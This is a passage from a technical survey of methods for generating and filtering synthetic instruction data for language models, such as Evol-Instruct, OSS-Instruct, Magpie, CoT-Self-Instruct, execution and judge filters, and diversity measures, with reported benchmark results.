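Handwritten tasks give the builder the most control, but a small set covers few subjects. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WizardCoder*, tried to get more out of Code Alpaca's 20,000 instructions by making them harder. They adapted Evol-Instruct, an earlier method for general instructions. GPT-3.5 received a programming task and a request to "increase the difficulty" in one of five ways:

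- add a new requirement, in about ten words
- replace a common requirement with a rarer one
- require more steps of reasoning
- include a piece of faulty code as a misleading reference
- demand a faster program or one that uses less memory, though not often

GPT-3.5 then answered the harder tasks. After each round, the researchers trained a model on all the data so far, and they stopped when the model's score on a separate set of problems fell. This gave about 78,000 examples. Training StarCoder, a 15-billion-parameter code model, on these examples raised its HumanEval score from 33.6% to 57.3%.

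That gain reflects both the harder tasks and GPT-3.5's answers, so it doesn't measure the effect of difficulty alone. The method also adds complexity to old tasks more readily than it introduces new subjects, and the ROUGE-L filter can let the longer versions through.

*Magicoder* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) takes new subjects from real code. Its method, OSS-Instruct, takes 1 to 15 consecutive lines from a random file and asks a model to write a problem inspired by them, together with a solution. The lines don't have to make sense on their own. Given a few import statements, including one for a library that simulates electric motors, GPT-3.5 wrote a task to train a program to control a motor. The opening lines of a banking program's main class led to a task to build a simple banking application.

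The researchers took one fragment from each of 80,000 files, half of them in Python and the rest in eight other languages, and used them to generate about 75,000 examples. Training on these examples raised CodeLlama-Python-7B's score on HumanEval+ from 34.1% to 55.5%. Training directly on real code worked less well. When the researchers trained the same model on 75,000 real functions with their comments, taken from the same collection of code, its HumanEval+ score stayed at 34.1% and its average in six other languages fell from 29.6% to 24.1%. They suspect that the comments often didn't match the code.

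The generator didn't have to be especially strong. Wei, Wang and colleagues repeated the process with Mixtral, an openly available model that scored 39.6% on the same test. With only 20,000 examples from Mixtral, CodeLlama-Python-7B again reached 55.5%, well above Mixtral's own score. Copying Mixtral's skill can't explain all of that improvement, so part of it must have come from CodeLlama's earlier training, the seed code, or both. Wei, Wang and colleagues kept incomplete solutions in the main dataset because they thought a model could still learn from them. Such solutions call for more caution when training a model to write secure code.

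Web pages contain many good answers without matching instructions. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) used a model to write the missing instructions. They trained one copy of LLaMA on 3,200 human-written pairs to predict the instruction from the answer, then had it write an instruction for each of 502,000 web passages. Another copy, trained on the same pairs to predict the answer from the instruction, rated each new pair from 1 to 5. The researchers trained on the best pairs, used the improved model to rate all the new pairs again, and kept 41,821 in the strictest selection.

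Adding more pairs didn't improve the model without the selection step. With 65 billion parameters and selected data, the model beat text-davinci-003 in 83.7% of comparisons, as judged by GPT-4. A similar model trained on 1,000 carefully chosen human examples won 62.7%. Because people wrote the answers, the style doesn't come from a chat model. But a web page can be outdated or wrong, and the model that rated the answers may not detect this.

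*InverseCoder* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also works backwards, but from code. The paper first tested whether code models were better at describing code than at writing it. A tuned CodeLlama model with 7 billion parameters solved 62.4% of a set of basic Python problems. When the model instead described the correct solutions and GPT-4 turned the descriptions back into code, 74.3% of the results worked. This supports the idea, though GPT-4 may account for some of the difference by filling gaps in the descriptions.

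For the real run they took code from a set of 110,000 examples that GPT-4 had written. A model already tuned on that set wrote ten instructions for each piece of code. To choose among them, the researchers asked the same model whether the code correctly answered the instruction and computed

score = exp(y) / (exp(y) + exp(n))

where y and n are the raw scores the model gives to the words "YES" and "NO" as its next token. The instruction with the highest score went into the dataset. A probability gives a finer ranking than a written grade, and small code models are poor at following complicated grading rules. The 90,363 new pairs, added to the original set, raised the HumanEval+ scores of three models by 3.1 to 3.7 points, or five to six problems.

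The model writes the new instructions itself, but all the code comes from GPT-4. The result therefore still depends on distillation, although Wu and colleagues present the method as a way for a model to improve without a stronger one. An inferred instruction can also leave out a fault in the code. If the original function is open to SQL injection, the instruction may describe only a lookup by name, and a model trained on the pair then learns to answer an innocent request with insecure code.

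*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses no seed except the chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's text from the model's. It gives Llama-3-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model has learned from many conversations what comes next, so it writes a plausible user's question. *Magpie* then sends the model that question in the normal way and stores the answer. A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, can steer the questions towards code or another language. The method requires control over the exact text the model receives, which usually means running an open model.

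Magpie cost about $0.12 per 1,000 examples with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and $1.10 with the 70-billion one. The researchers also used the smaller Llama to generate data with Self-Instruct. After a correction for answer length, a pretrained Llama fine-tuned on the Self-Instruct data won 7.2% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, while one fine-tuned on Magpie's data won 22.0%. The Magpie dataset had three times as many examples, so the method doesn't account for all of the difference.

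More than half of the questions in the 70-billion model's data were requests for information, and few required reasoning. A model trained on a filtered part of this data solved 47.9% of school mathematics problems, compared with 71.7% for the official Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Adding 150,000 questions on mathematics, code and reasoning raised this to 63.1%. An empty prompt is therefore a poor choice for a coding dataset unless the builder steers the model or uses one specialised in code.

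### What open models used in 2025 and 2026

Those schemes date from 2023 and 2024. Recent open models combine several of their ideas, usually with a strong generator and real material as seeds. The developers of OLMo 2 started with existing instruction sets and added synthetic tasks based on personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. For a later stage of training, they also sampled answers from their own development models.

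*Olmo 3* (2025) reports taking more prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The developers kept many older prompts but replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. The same can be done with any old dataset, since questions go out of date more slowly than answers. According to a breakdown in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), WildChat supplied 302,406 of the roughly 2.1 million examples. Another 186,345 were Python problems, and 227,579 were for teaching tool use.

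The seeds for code are now often whole software projects. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes tasks made from real problem reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open code model, served as the teacher and worked through these tasks step by step. NVIDIA took solutions to mathematics and programming problems from two other open models, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek-R1.

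The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) gives the fullest account. The same 480-billion-parameter model generated both the questions and the answers from web pages, and could skip pages that were too poor to use. The team also made about 800,000 repair tasks by inserting bugs into working projects. They kept a bug only if it made an existing test fail and removing it made the test pass again, so each task had a reliable check. They filtered some of the coding answers in the final tuning data for security as well as correctness.

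They used as little synthetic data as they could in the stage before tuning. They warn that too much of it improves the targeted tasks but makes answers less varied and the model harder to adapt to other tasks. They also stopped rewriting web pages in the style of Wikipedia because the generator sometimes made up references.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) shows that distillation now extends well beyond instruction data. Each of its two models first trained on a trillion tokens with the next-larger Nemotron model as teacher. For the larger of the two, the developers later trained specialised teachers and combined their abilities through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and learns from the probabilities the teachers assign to them. A builder therefore no longer has to choose strictly between training text close to the student's own style and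 guidance from a stronger model.

The table compares the earlier schemes. Dollar amounts are per 1,000 instructions or examples, at the prices of the time.

| Scheme | Generator | Seed | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | The target model | 175 human tasks | About $11 | Many wrong answers |
| Alpaca, Code Alpaca | A stronger chat model | 175 or 21 human tasks | Under $10 | Licence limits, copied errors |
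| Evol-Instruct | A stronger chat model | Existing instructions | Rewriting and answering in every round | Harder tasks on the same subjects |
| OSS-Instruct | A chat model, often stronger | 1 to 15 lines of code | One reply per example | Unchecked solutions |
| Instruction backtranslation | The target model | Web pages and 3,200 human pairs | Training two helper models, rating every pair | Wrong or outdated pages |
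| SelfCodeAlign | The target model | Filtered functions | Several answers and test runs per task | Faulty tests, limited skill |
| InverseCoder | The target model, already tuned | Code from an existing dataset | Ten instructions per piece of code | Faults in the old code |
| Magpie | An open chat model | Chat template only | $0.12 to $1.10 | Too few reasoning tasks |

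## Checking that the generated examples are correct

The original filters never checked an answer, so one of the researchers went through a sample by hand. Wang and colleagues drew 200 instructions at random, with one example for each, and the annotator asked three questions about every example:

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Does the input suit the instruction? | 79% |
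| Is the output a correct and acceptable answer? | 58% |
| All three | 54% |

GPT-3 was much better at inventing tasks than at doing them. Only one person judged the examples, and the sample was small enough that the true share of fully valid ones could be about seven percentage points higher or lower. The third row doesn't matter if the examples are used as test prompts, but unsuitable inputs still do.

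The researchers also measured the effect of improving the outputs. They kept every instruction and input and had InstructGPT-003, the best general-purpose model available to them, rewrite all the outputs. GPT-3 trained on the new outputs did 10% better in the human ratings than GPT-3 trained on its own outputs. The new outputs were probably more helpful as well as more accurate, so correctness may explain only part of that gain.

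### Why faulty examples still helped

Wang and colleagues point out that most of the faulty outputs were partly correct or at least in the right format. Such examples could still teach GPT-3 to answer and then stop.

Models can also learn to reason from solutions with wrong final answers. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) sampled 3,000 mathematics problems and trained models on worked solutions whose final answers were either all correct or all incorrect. The incorrect solutions gave most of the improvement that the correct ones gave, and average results on science and coding tests were nearly identical. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written solutions with wrong final answers can work better than correct human-written ones. It argues that this is because the model-written solutions resemble what the trained model would write itself, and many of their steps are sound.

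These experiments measured average scores, which barely change if a model learns to make a rare but serious mistake. For example, a model that learns to build SQL commands from user text can still do well on all of these tests. The results are a reason to worry less about noise in general, but they don't justify leaving a known fault in the data.

### The main kinds of check

Builders have five main ways to check examples automatically, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

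| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Cost per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on length and format | Empty, cut-off or unreadable answers | Wrong answers in the right format | Almost nothing |
| Agreement among sampled answers | Occasional slips, ambiguous questions | Mistakes the model makes every time | Several more answers |
| Judging or reward model | Irrelevant or incomplete answers | Well-written errors | One or more model calls |
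| Running the code | Crashes and wrong results | Whatever the tests don't cover, including most security flaws | Writing tests and running them in a sandbox |
| Simulator | Actions that are impossible in the simulated world | Working programs that do the wrong task | Several runs, once someone has built the simulator |

Most builders combine several checks. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical sequence that removes near-duplicates, then incoherent text, then examples that break format rules, and finally those that a judging or reward model scores poorly. This order saves money because the expensive model calls run only on examples that passed the cheaper stages.

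For code, the most useful rule that takes little compute is to run a parser, which reads a program's structure without executing it. This finds programs that are cut off partway through or contain syntax errors. But no rule of this kind would detect that Alpaca had named the wrong capital for Tanzania.

### Agreement among sampled answers

If a model answers the same question several times and mostly gets the same result, that result is more likely to be right, because mistakes tend to differ from each other. A self-consistency filter keeps a question only if the most common answer makes up a large enough share of the responses, often half.

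*CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) combined a stricter check with a new way to write questions. The researchers gave the generator, Qwen3-4B, two existing questions. It used chain of thought (CoT), the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, to produce a new question of similar difficulty, and then solved it. The model then answered the new question several more times from scratch. The researchers kept the question only if the majority answer matched the model's original answer, a test they call answer consistency.

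They used the questions to train Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts each problem many times and gets a reward when its final answer matches the stored one. A wrong stored answer does more harm here than in ordinary instruction tuning, because the model gets no reward for solving the problem correctly. The scores below are averages over three mathematics tests and one science test:

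| Training data | Questions | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.1 |
| s1k, a curated set of existing questions | 893 | 44.6 |
| Self-Instruct, no reasoning | 5,000 | 42.7 |
| Self-Instruct, reasoning only for the answers | 5,000 | 49.5 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, unfiltered | 5,000 | 53.0 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, self-consistency filter | 4,034 | 55.1 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, answer-consistency filter | 2,926 | 57.2 |

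The filters improved the result even though they left less data. When the researchers cut every set to 893 questions, CoT-Self-Instruct scored 50.9% without a filter and 54.2% with the answer-consistency filter, while Self-Instruct with reasoned answers scored 49.1%. The filter therefore added 3.3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 from the planning.

The filter also depends on the quality of the first answer. When Qwen3-4B wrote its questions and answers without reasoning, only 646 of 5,000 questions passed, and training on them gave a score of just 45.1%.

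Agreement among a model's answers has two weaknesses as a test of correctness. If the model misunderstands something in the same way every time, the majority answer will be wrong. Its answers to hard questions also vary more, so filtering by agreement tends to remove those questions along with the faulty ones.

Comparing final answers also reveals little about the reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) studies models trained to solve school mathematics problems with checkable steps. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of this invalid reasoning passed every syntax and arithmetic check, and failed only when the researchers checked how the quantities in the problem depended on one another.

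Two correct programs rarely have the same code, so the vote has to compare their outputs. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran several programs for each competition problem on the same inputs and took the most common output as correct. The programs came from two models, which makes a shared mistake less likely. On existing problems with known answers, a vote among eight programs was right 94.7% of the time.

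It did worse on the problems that models had invented. People checked 150 of them and found that 90.0% were well defined, and that 87.3% of the voted outputs and 87.3% of the chosen solutions were correct. A filter had already removed about 36.9% of the tasks because GPT-5 failed every test on them. Wu and colleagues assumed that such tasks were ambiguous or incomplete, but the filter may also have removed some valid but hard problems.

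### Judging models and reward models

Tasks like writing an email or an essay have no single correct answer to vote on, so builders often use another model to grade the answer. A judging model writes an assessment or assigns a grade, while a reward model, trained on comparisons between answers, returns only a number.

Yu and colleagues used a reward model to select instructions as well. Their method samples several answers to each instruction, scores each answer, and uses the lowest score as the instruction's score. A clear instruction should rarely produce a terrible answer, so one very low score suggests a problem with the instruction. For each prompt, they generated 32 instructions and kept the one with the highest score.

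CoT-Self-Instruct trained Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on different sets of instructions and had two GPT-4 models compare its answers with those of other models. It won an average of 47.4% of comparisons with Self-Instruct data, 53.9% with unfiltered CoT-Self-Instruct data, and 54.7% after filtering. Filtering real users' requests raised the win rate more, from 46.8% to 50.7%, which the researchers attribute to human data being noisier. They also had to favour shorter answers among those with similar rewards, because judges tend to prefer long answers and training can make answers increasingly long.

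A judging model can also be useful for code. Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeInstruct*, generated five million Python tasks with solutions. The model that wrote the solutions, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, also wrote ten tests for each and graded it for meeting the requirements, correct logic and handling of unusual inputs. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on four selections of 500,000 examples each:

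| Selection | HumanEval+ (%) | MBPP+ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.8 | 70.1 |
| Failed all tests | 75.3 | 69.8 |
| Passed all tests | 78.4 | 70.4 |
| Top grade from the judging model | 80.5 | 71.4 |

Selecting examples with the judging model beat random selection by about four problems on HumanEval+, while selecting them with tests beat it by only about one. Both checks were lenient, since a model is likely to judge its own solution correct. The comparison therefore shows only that this model's grades were more useful than its tests, not that grading beats testing in general.

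### Running the code

The result for tests was weak in *OpenCodeInstruct*, whereas an execution filter clearly helped in SelfCodeAlign, which could choose among several answers to the same task. Ahmad and colleagues had only one answer per task, so whenever it failed they lost the task as well, even if the test was at fault. They think this loss of variety cancelled much of the benefit.

The effect was much larger in Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues' *OpenCodeReasoning* (2025). They collected solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, to competition problems that came with tests. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on different parts of the data and tested it on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems:

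| Training data | Examples | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 445,618 | 54.1 |
| Only correct solutions | 151,251 | 47.0 |
| Only incorrect solutions | 151,251 | 52.3 |

The incorrect solutions were more useful for training because they came from harder problems, which DeepSeek-R1 often failed. So filtering by tests had also made the training set easier. *Hint Tuning* (2026) describes the same problem in mathematics. Training on 1,000 solutions gave a score of 50.0% on AIME25, a set of competition problems, while training on only the 421 correct ones gave 43.3%. Some of that gap may be due to the smaller size of the training set, but the filter had mainly removed long attempts at difficult problems.

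A builder who has the budget should therefore ask the model for another answer when one fails, and drop the task only after several failures. Comparing the difficulty of the tasks before and after filtering also helps.

### Tests that repeat the program's mistake

Few generated tasks come with tests, so a model usually has to write those too. Suppose the task is to count the days from one date to another, including both dates. A model that subtracts one date from the other gets one day too few. If the same model writes the test, it may make the same mistake and expect two days for 1 to 3 May instead of three, so the faulty program passes.

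Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often this happens. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote ten programs for each task in three standard collections. The researchers kept one faulty program per task, choosing faults that few of the existing tests exposed. They then had a model write new tests, either in the conversation that contained the faulty program or in a fresh one that contained only the task. A test counted as finding the fault if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed it.

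Tests that models wrote after seeing the faulty program found about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task alone. All five models did worse after seeing the program. Asking them to reason first or to check their own tests didn't solve the problem, and neither did writing more tests. With self-checking, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 but still found fewer faults.

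Nearly all the test suites ran more than 90% of the lines, whichever way the model had written the tests, so low coverage wasn't the problem either. Tests based on the task were often less likely to expose a difference in behaviour, yet they found more faults, so their expected results were probably better. Konstantinou and colleagues didn't check those results directly.

The model should therefore write tests from the task description, in a separate conversation, before it writes any code. This removes only some of the mistakes that the tests and code share, because the model may misread the task the same way both times. Even the independent tests missed three-quarters of these faults, although the researchers had deliberately chosen faults that were difficult to catch. SelfCodeAlign carries the same risk because the model writes its own tests.

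### A simulator for robot programs

The right result of a robot-control program depends on what is in the building. A program that fetches a pen fails in a simulated building without one, so a simulator with a fixed set of objects would reject many good programs. Hu, Li and colleagues solved this problem in *Robo-Instruct* with a simulator that creates the simulated world as the program runs.

At the start, it records only where the robot is. Every other fact is undefined until the program needs it, and then the simulator randomly makes it true or false and remembers the choice. If a program asks whether there is a pen in the room, the answer may be yes in one run and no in the next. The simulator runs each program several times and rejects it if any run fails. This is how it finds faults such as the following:

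```python
if not is_in_room("watering can"):
    pick("watering can")   # there is nothing to pick up
```

Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the instructions and programs. When the simulator rejected a program, the model wrote another, up to three times, and the researchers dropped the instruction if these retries failed. A program can also run without errors but not do what the instruction says. For example, one instruction told the robot to ask in each room whether there was a key, but the program had it look for the key instead. When this happened, the model rewrote the instruction to match the program, which is easier than fixing the code.

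Hu and colleagues trained CodeLlama-Python-7B on 5,000 examples from each method and tested it on RoboEval, a set of 16 tasks for service robots. The scores give the percentage of programs that did the task correctly on the first attempt:

| Training data | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.00 | 39.31 |
| Self-Instruct | 55.00 | 52.69 |
| Self-Instruct without unsolvable instructions | 60.00 | 57.62 |
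| The same, with instructions rewritten | 58.75 | 59.81 |
| The same, with programs checked but no rewriting | 63.75 | 63.88 |
| Robo-Instruct, with both | 68.75 | 66.00 |

The full method raised the score by 28.75 percentage points at temperature 0, and plain Self-Instruct, without any checking, accounts for 15 of those points. The simulator clearly helped, but rewriting the instructions gave mixed results unless the simulator had also checked the programs. With both steps, the small model scored far higher than the model that wrote its training data (48.75%) and slightly higher than GPT-3.5 (67.5%), but lower than GPT-4 (83.75%).

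Sixteen tasks are too few to draw conclusions from small differences. The researchers also warn that if the generator keeps failing at some kind of task, that kind will be missing from the data. The approach needs a domain with clear rules, such as that a robot can carry only one object at a time. For ordinary software, someone would first have to write down what counts as a valid action.

### Selecting a small subset

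Developers who have more examples than they need can rank them and train on the best. AlpaGasus, a 2023 project, used GPT-3.5-Turbo to grade Alpaca's 52,000 examples and kept the roughly 9,000 that scored at least 4.5 out of 5. For LIMA, also from 2023, people chose or wrote 1,000 examples by hand.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, compared these methods with the very simple one of taking the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. They trained Llama-2-7B on each set and had GPT-4 compare the results. The model trained on the longest answers beat the LIMA model in 46.3% of comparisons and lost 28.3%, with the rest tied. It also beat a model trained on the 1,000 examples with the highest grades. Yet GPT-3.5-Turbo had given most of the longest examples only 3.5, so its grades were a poor guide to which examples were useful for training.

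To test whether GPT-4 simply prefers long answers, the researchers forced the competing models to write answers of similar length. GPT-4 still preferred the model trained on the longest answers. The researchers also collected 425 judgements from people who were told to ignore length, and these favoured that model over one trained on all of Alpaca 71.0% of the time.

However, choosing the longest examples doesn't always work better than choosing the ones a judge grades highest. When Zhao and colleagues selected from a different dataset, made with Evol-Instruct, training on the highest-graded examples gave a 4.32% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, and training on the longest gave 4.09%. With the larger Llama-2-13B and Alpaca's data, the two methods were about equal. But sorting by length needs no model calls, so a selection method that needs thousands of them should at least beat it.

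Another of their experiments shows how much presentation can affect a judge's scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote the 1,000 long answers, with instructions to keep the content but improve the detail and structure, for example by adding bullet points. Training on the new versions raised the win rate from 3.16% to 6.00%, although the model's answers became slightly shorter. Some of the improvement was real, since scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning also rose by about two points, but that gain is small compared with the near doubling of the win rate. Anyone who selects data with a judging model should therefore evaluate the result some other way, because the judge's scores may only reflect a style it already favored when selecting the data.

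For code, a test suite can provide that independent evaluation. Lei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *QAQ*, used one to compare ways of selecting a quarter of about 310,000 generated coding examples. Their own method measures how much easier it is to predict the question after seeing the answer:

RMI = log PPL(Q) − log PPL(Q | A)

RMI stands for reverse mutual information, and PPL is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A low RMI suggests that the answer has little to do with the question. In one such pair, the question was just "Hi!" and the reply was incoherent. A very high RMI is also suspicious, because the answer may merely repeat the question's words. One request was for code to "convert a gritty sulla matrix", which doesn't exist, and the generator wrote valid code that used the same invented terms. A judge that checks only the code could easily miss the problem.

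To select examples, Lei and colleagues compared the rankings of a 6.7-billion-parameter model and a much smaller one, and kept those that only the larger model ranked highly. They trained DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on each selection:

| Selection | Share of data | HumanEval+ (%) | MBPP+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 72.6 | 59.5 |
| Random | 25% | 69.5 | 57.7 |
| Answers that stay hard to predict given the question | 25% | 66.5 | 54.8 |
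| Most similar to sample benchmark problems | 25% | 71.3 | 59.0 |
| QAQ | 25% | 72.0 | 58.7 |

QAQ nearly matched the full dataset, but the similarity method did about as well. The third method, a common one that selects answers that are hard to predict, was worse than choosing at random. An answer can be hard to predict because the task is difficult or because the answer is nonsense, and in noisy data the method selects many of the nonsensical ones. Comparing against a random sample of the same size is therefore as necessary as comparing against the longest answers.

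The best selection also depends on what the trained model will have to do. *SPARQ* (2025) reports that selecting reasoning problems for quality helped most on problems similar to the training data, while selecting for variety helped on unfamiliar ones. With 96 attempts per problem, a model trained on a varied selection solved 25% of the unfamiliar problems, compared with 19% for one trained on a random selection.

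## Keeping the instructions varied

Selection can only keep variety that the generator has produced, and generators repeat themselves. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) asked GPT-5-mini 200 times for five exam questions in biology and computer science, clearing the conversation after each batch. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50. The figure was 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for packaging ideas, so repetition depends heavily on the subject.

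Lingo and Chhajer found near-duplicates by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison, cosine similarity, is close to 1 for texts that mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They counted any pair above 0.85 as near-duplicates.

This kind of repetition happens within one generation run, while the model's parameters stay the same. It differs from model collapse, in which each new model is trained on the output of earlier ones and gradually loses variety and quality. Someone who generates a dataset once and trains on it once mainly has to deal with repetition.

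### Why a generator repeats itself

The simplest cause of repetition is that separate calls share no memory. If a generator produces a sorting task 5% of the time, 1,000 separate calls will produce about 50 sorting tasks, because the last call starts from the same prompt as the first. Self-Instruct varies the prompt by choosing examples at random, but each prompt to GPT-3 still contains only eight of the thousands of instructions in the pool.

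Models also strongly favour a few answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 answers per request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's answers to one request was above 0.8. Answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, though the researchers note that this only gives a sense of the scale, since answers to the same request naturally share a subject. In their clearest example, 25 models wrote 1,250 metaphors about time, which formed two visible groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

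Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this to the ratings that developers use to train chat models. People tend to prefer familiar text. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and found that the raters still gave higher helpfulness scores to the answer a pretrained model considered more probable. They describe the rating r of an answer y to a prompt x as

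r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + noise

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref is its probability under the pretrained model, and α measures the raters' preference for typical text. They estimated α at 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another. If developers train a model to get high ratings, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the pretrained model, the best possible result is

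π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Suppose a pretrained model proposes three equally useful tasks with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With γ = 2, these become 78%, 20% and 2%, so the model rarely proposes the third task.

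Ratings can't fully explain the narrowing, because most of it happens before developers use them. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems at each stage of training Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Variety, defined as one minus the average similarity, was 45.4% for the pretrained model, 20.8% after instruction tuning, and 10.8% after training on preferences between answers. Instruction tuning accounts for about 25 of the 35 points lost.

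In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that the sameness starts even earlier, in pretraining. They repeated the *Artificial Hivemind* test on four open models and found that answers were already very similar after instruction tuning, with only modest increases later. They then trained the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B on 950 general instructions and 30 metaphors, none of them about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope. When they asked the trained model for 100 metaphors about each of those five subjects, it had a favourite image for four of them, which it couldn't have learned from the metaphors in its tuning data.

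Next they added one metaphor for each subject to the training data. When it used an image the model already favoured, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the new metaphors. When it used the model's sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%. Comparisons with food, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, and 48% of the metaphors about time still used a river. The model used the sandwich metaphor only when the training data contained five to seven copies of it.

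The experiment covers one small model and one kind of request, but it supports the view that instruction tuning brings out preferences the model already has. Fortier and colleagues also got pretrained models to converge using certain prompts alone. Switching from a chat model to a pretrained generator may therefore increase variety, but it doesn't guarantee it. By contrast, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, write more varied text than the text they should match, and that fine-tuning can correct either too little or too much variety.

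### Measuring variety

Wang and colleagues ran a parser over their 52,445 generated instructions to find each one's main verb and its direct object, such as "write" and "essay". The parser found a verb with an object in only 26,559 of them. The rest were questions or had a more complex structure, like "Classify whether this tweet contains political content or not." The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, covered 14% of all the instructions, but about 28% of those in which the parser found a verb and object. The 14% figure may therefore overstate the variety.

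Other common measures are word overlap, average embedding similarity and the number of clusters, which are groups of texts with similar embeddings. Four invented coding tasks show how the measures differ:

- A: Write a function that finds an item by name
- B: Write a function that looks up a product by its title
- C: Write a function that sorts a list of names
- D: Create a script that searches the stock table for a product name

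A, B and D are much the same task, and C is different. The embedding scores in the table are also invented, and are based on an assumed similarity of 0.9 between any two of the lookup tasks and 0.4 between each of them and C.

| Measure | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Verb and object | "write function" three times, "create script" once | Groups C with A and B, and separates D |
| ROUGE-L | 0.50 for A and B, 0.50 for B and C | Gives a reworded task and a new task the same score |
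| Average embedding similarity | 0.65 | Doesn't show that three of the four are near-copies |
| Number of clusters | 2 | Doesn't show how many tasks each cluster holds |

The ROUGE-L filter, with its limit of 0.7, would keep all four tasks. Embeddings handle rewording much better, but they can miss details that matter in code. Two requests to look up an item by name may have almost the same embedding even if one searches a Python list and the other searches an SQL database, where SQL injection is possible. A builder who cares about such details should track them directly, for example by counting how many tasks use a database, a file or a web request.

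### Temperature and topic lists

Raising the temperature is the easiest remedy to try, but it mostly changes the wording. Jiang and colleagues repeated their test at a temperature of 2.0, using min-p sampling to remove very unlikely tokens and keep the text readable. Extreme repetition fell, but 61.2% of the answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Some services also don't offer the setting. Lingo and Chhajer had planned to test it with GPT-5-mini, but OpenAI's interface for that model had no temperature control.

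To vary what the generator writes about, the builder can ask a model for a list of topics and put a different one in each prompt. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, used lists of different lengths to produce sets of 30,000 short stories that varied to different degrees. They trained models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters on each set and measured how well the models predicted human-written stories. More variety generally helped, but training on human-written stories always gave better results.

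The more varied sets also resembled the real stories less. Their KL divergence from the real stories, which would be 0 if the distributions matched, rose from 2.45 for the least varied set to 3.02 for the most varied. When the researchers mixed generated and real data, moderately varied data helped if real examples were scarce, while highly varied data did harm. For a coding dataset, it is therefore better to choose topics from the libraries and kinds of program that users will ask about than to let a model list topics without restriction.

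### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, verbalized sampling, changes only the prompt. The builder asks for, say, five answers at once and has the model state a probability for each. The prompt can also ask only for unusual answers, such as those with probabilities below 0.10. The idea is that asking for a whole distribution of jokes makes a varied set the most likely reply, whereas a request for one joke will most likely get a stock joke. When the researchers asked for the name of a US state, models kept answering California or Texas, but when they asked for a distribution, the answers roughly matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

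In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one answer at a time. With the Tulu model, variety stayed around 30% after every stage of training, whereas it fell to 10.8% with ordinary prompts.

They also used the method to generate training data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition mathematics questions with every kind of prompt, and Qwen3-32B wrote the answers. The researchers then trained three models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on each set. These are the average scores on three mathematics tests:

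| How the generator wrote its questions | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| No training on generated questions | 32.8 |
| One per call | 30.6 |
| One per call, after reasoning | 33.7 |
| One after another in the same conversation | 33.2 |
| Five per call | 34.3 |
| Five per call, with probabilities | 36.1 |
| Five per call, with probabilities, after reasoning | 36.9 |
| Repeated requests for five with probabilities in the same conversation | 37.5 |

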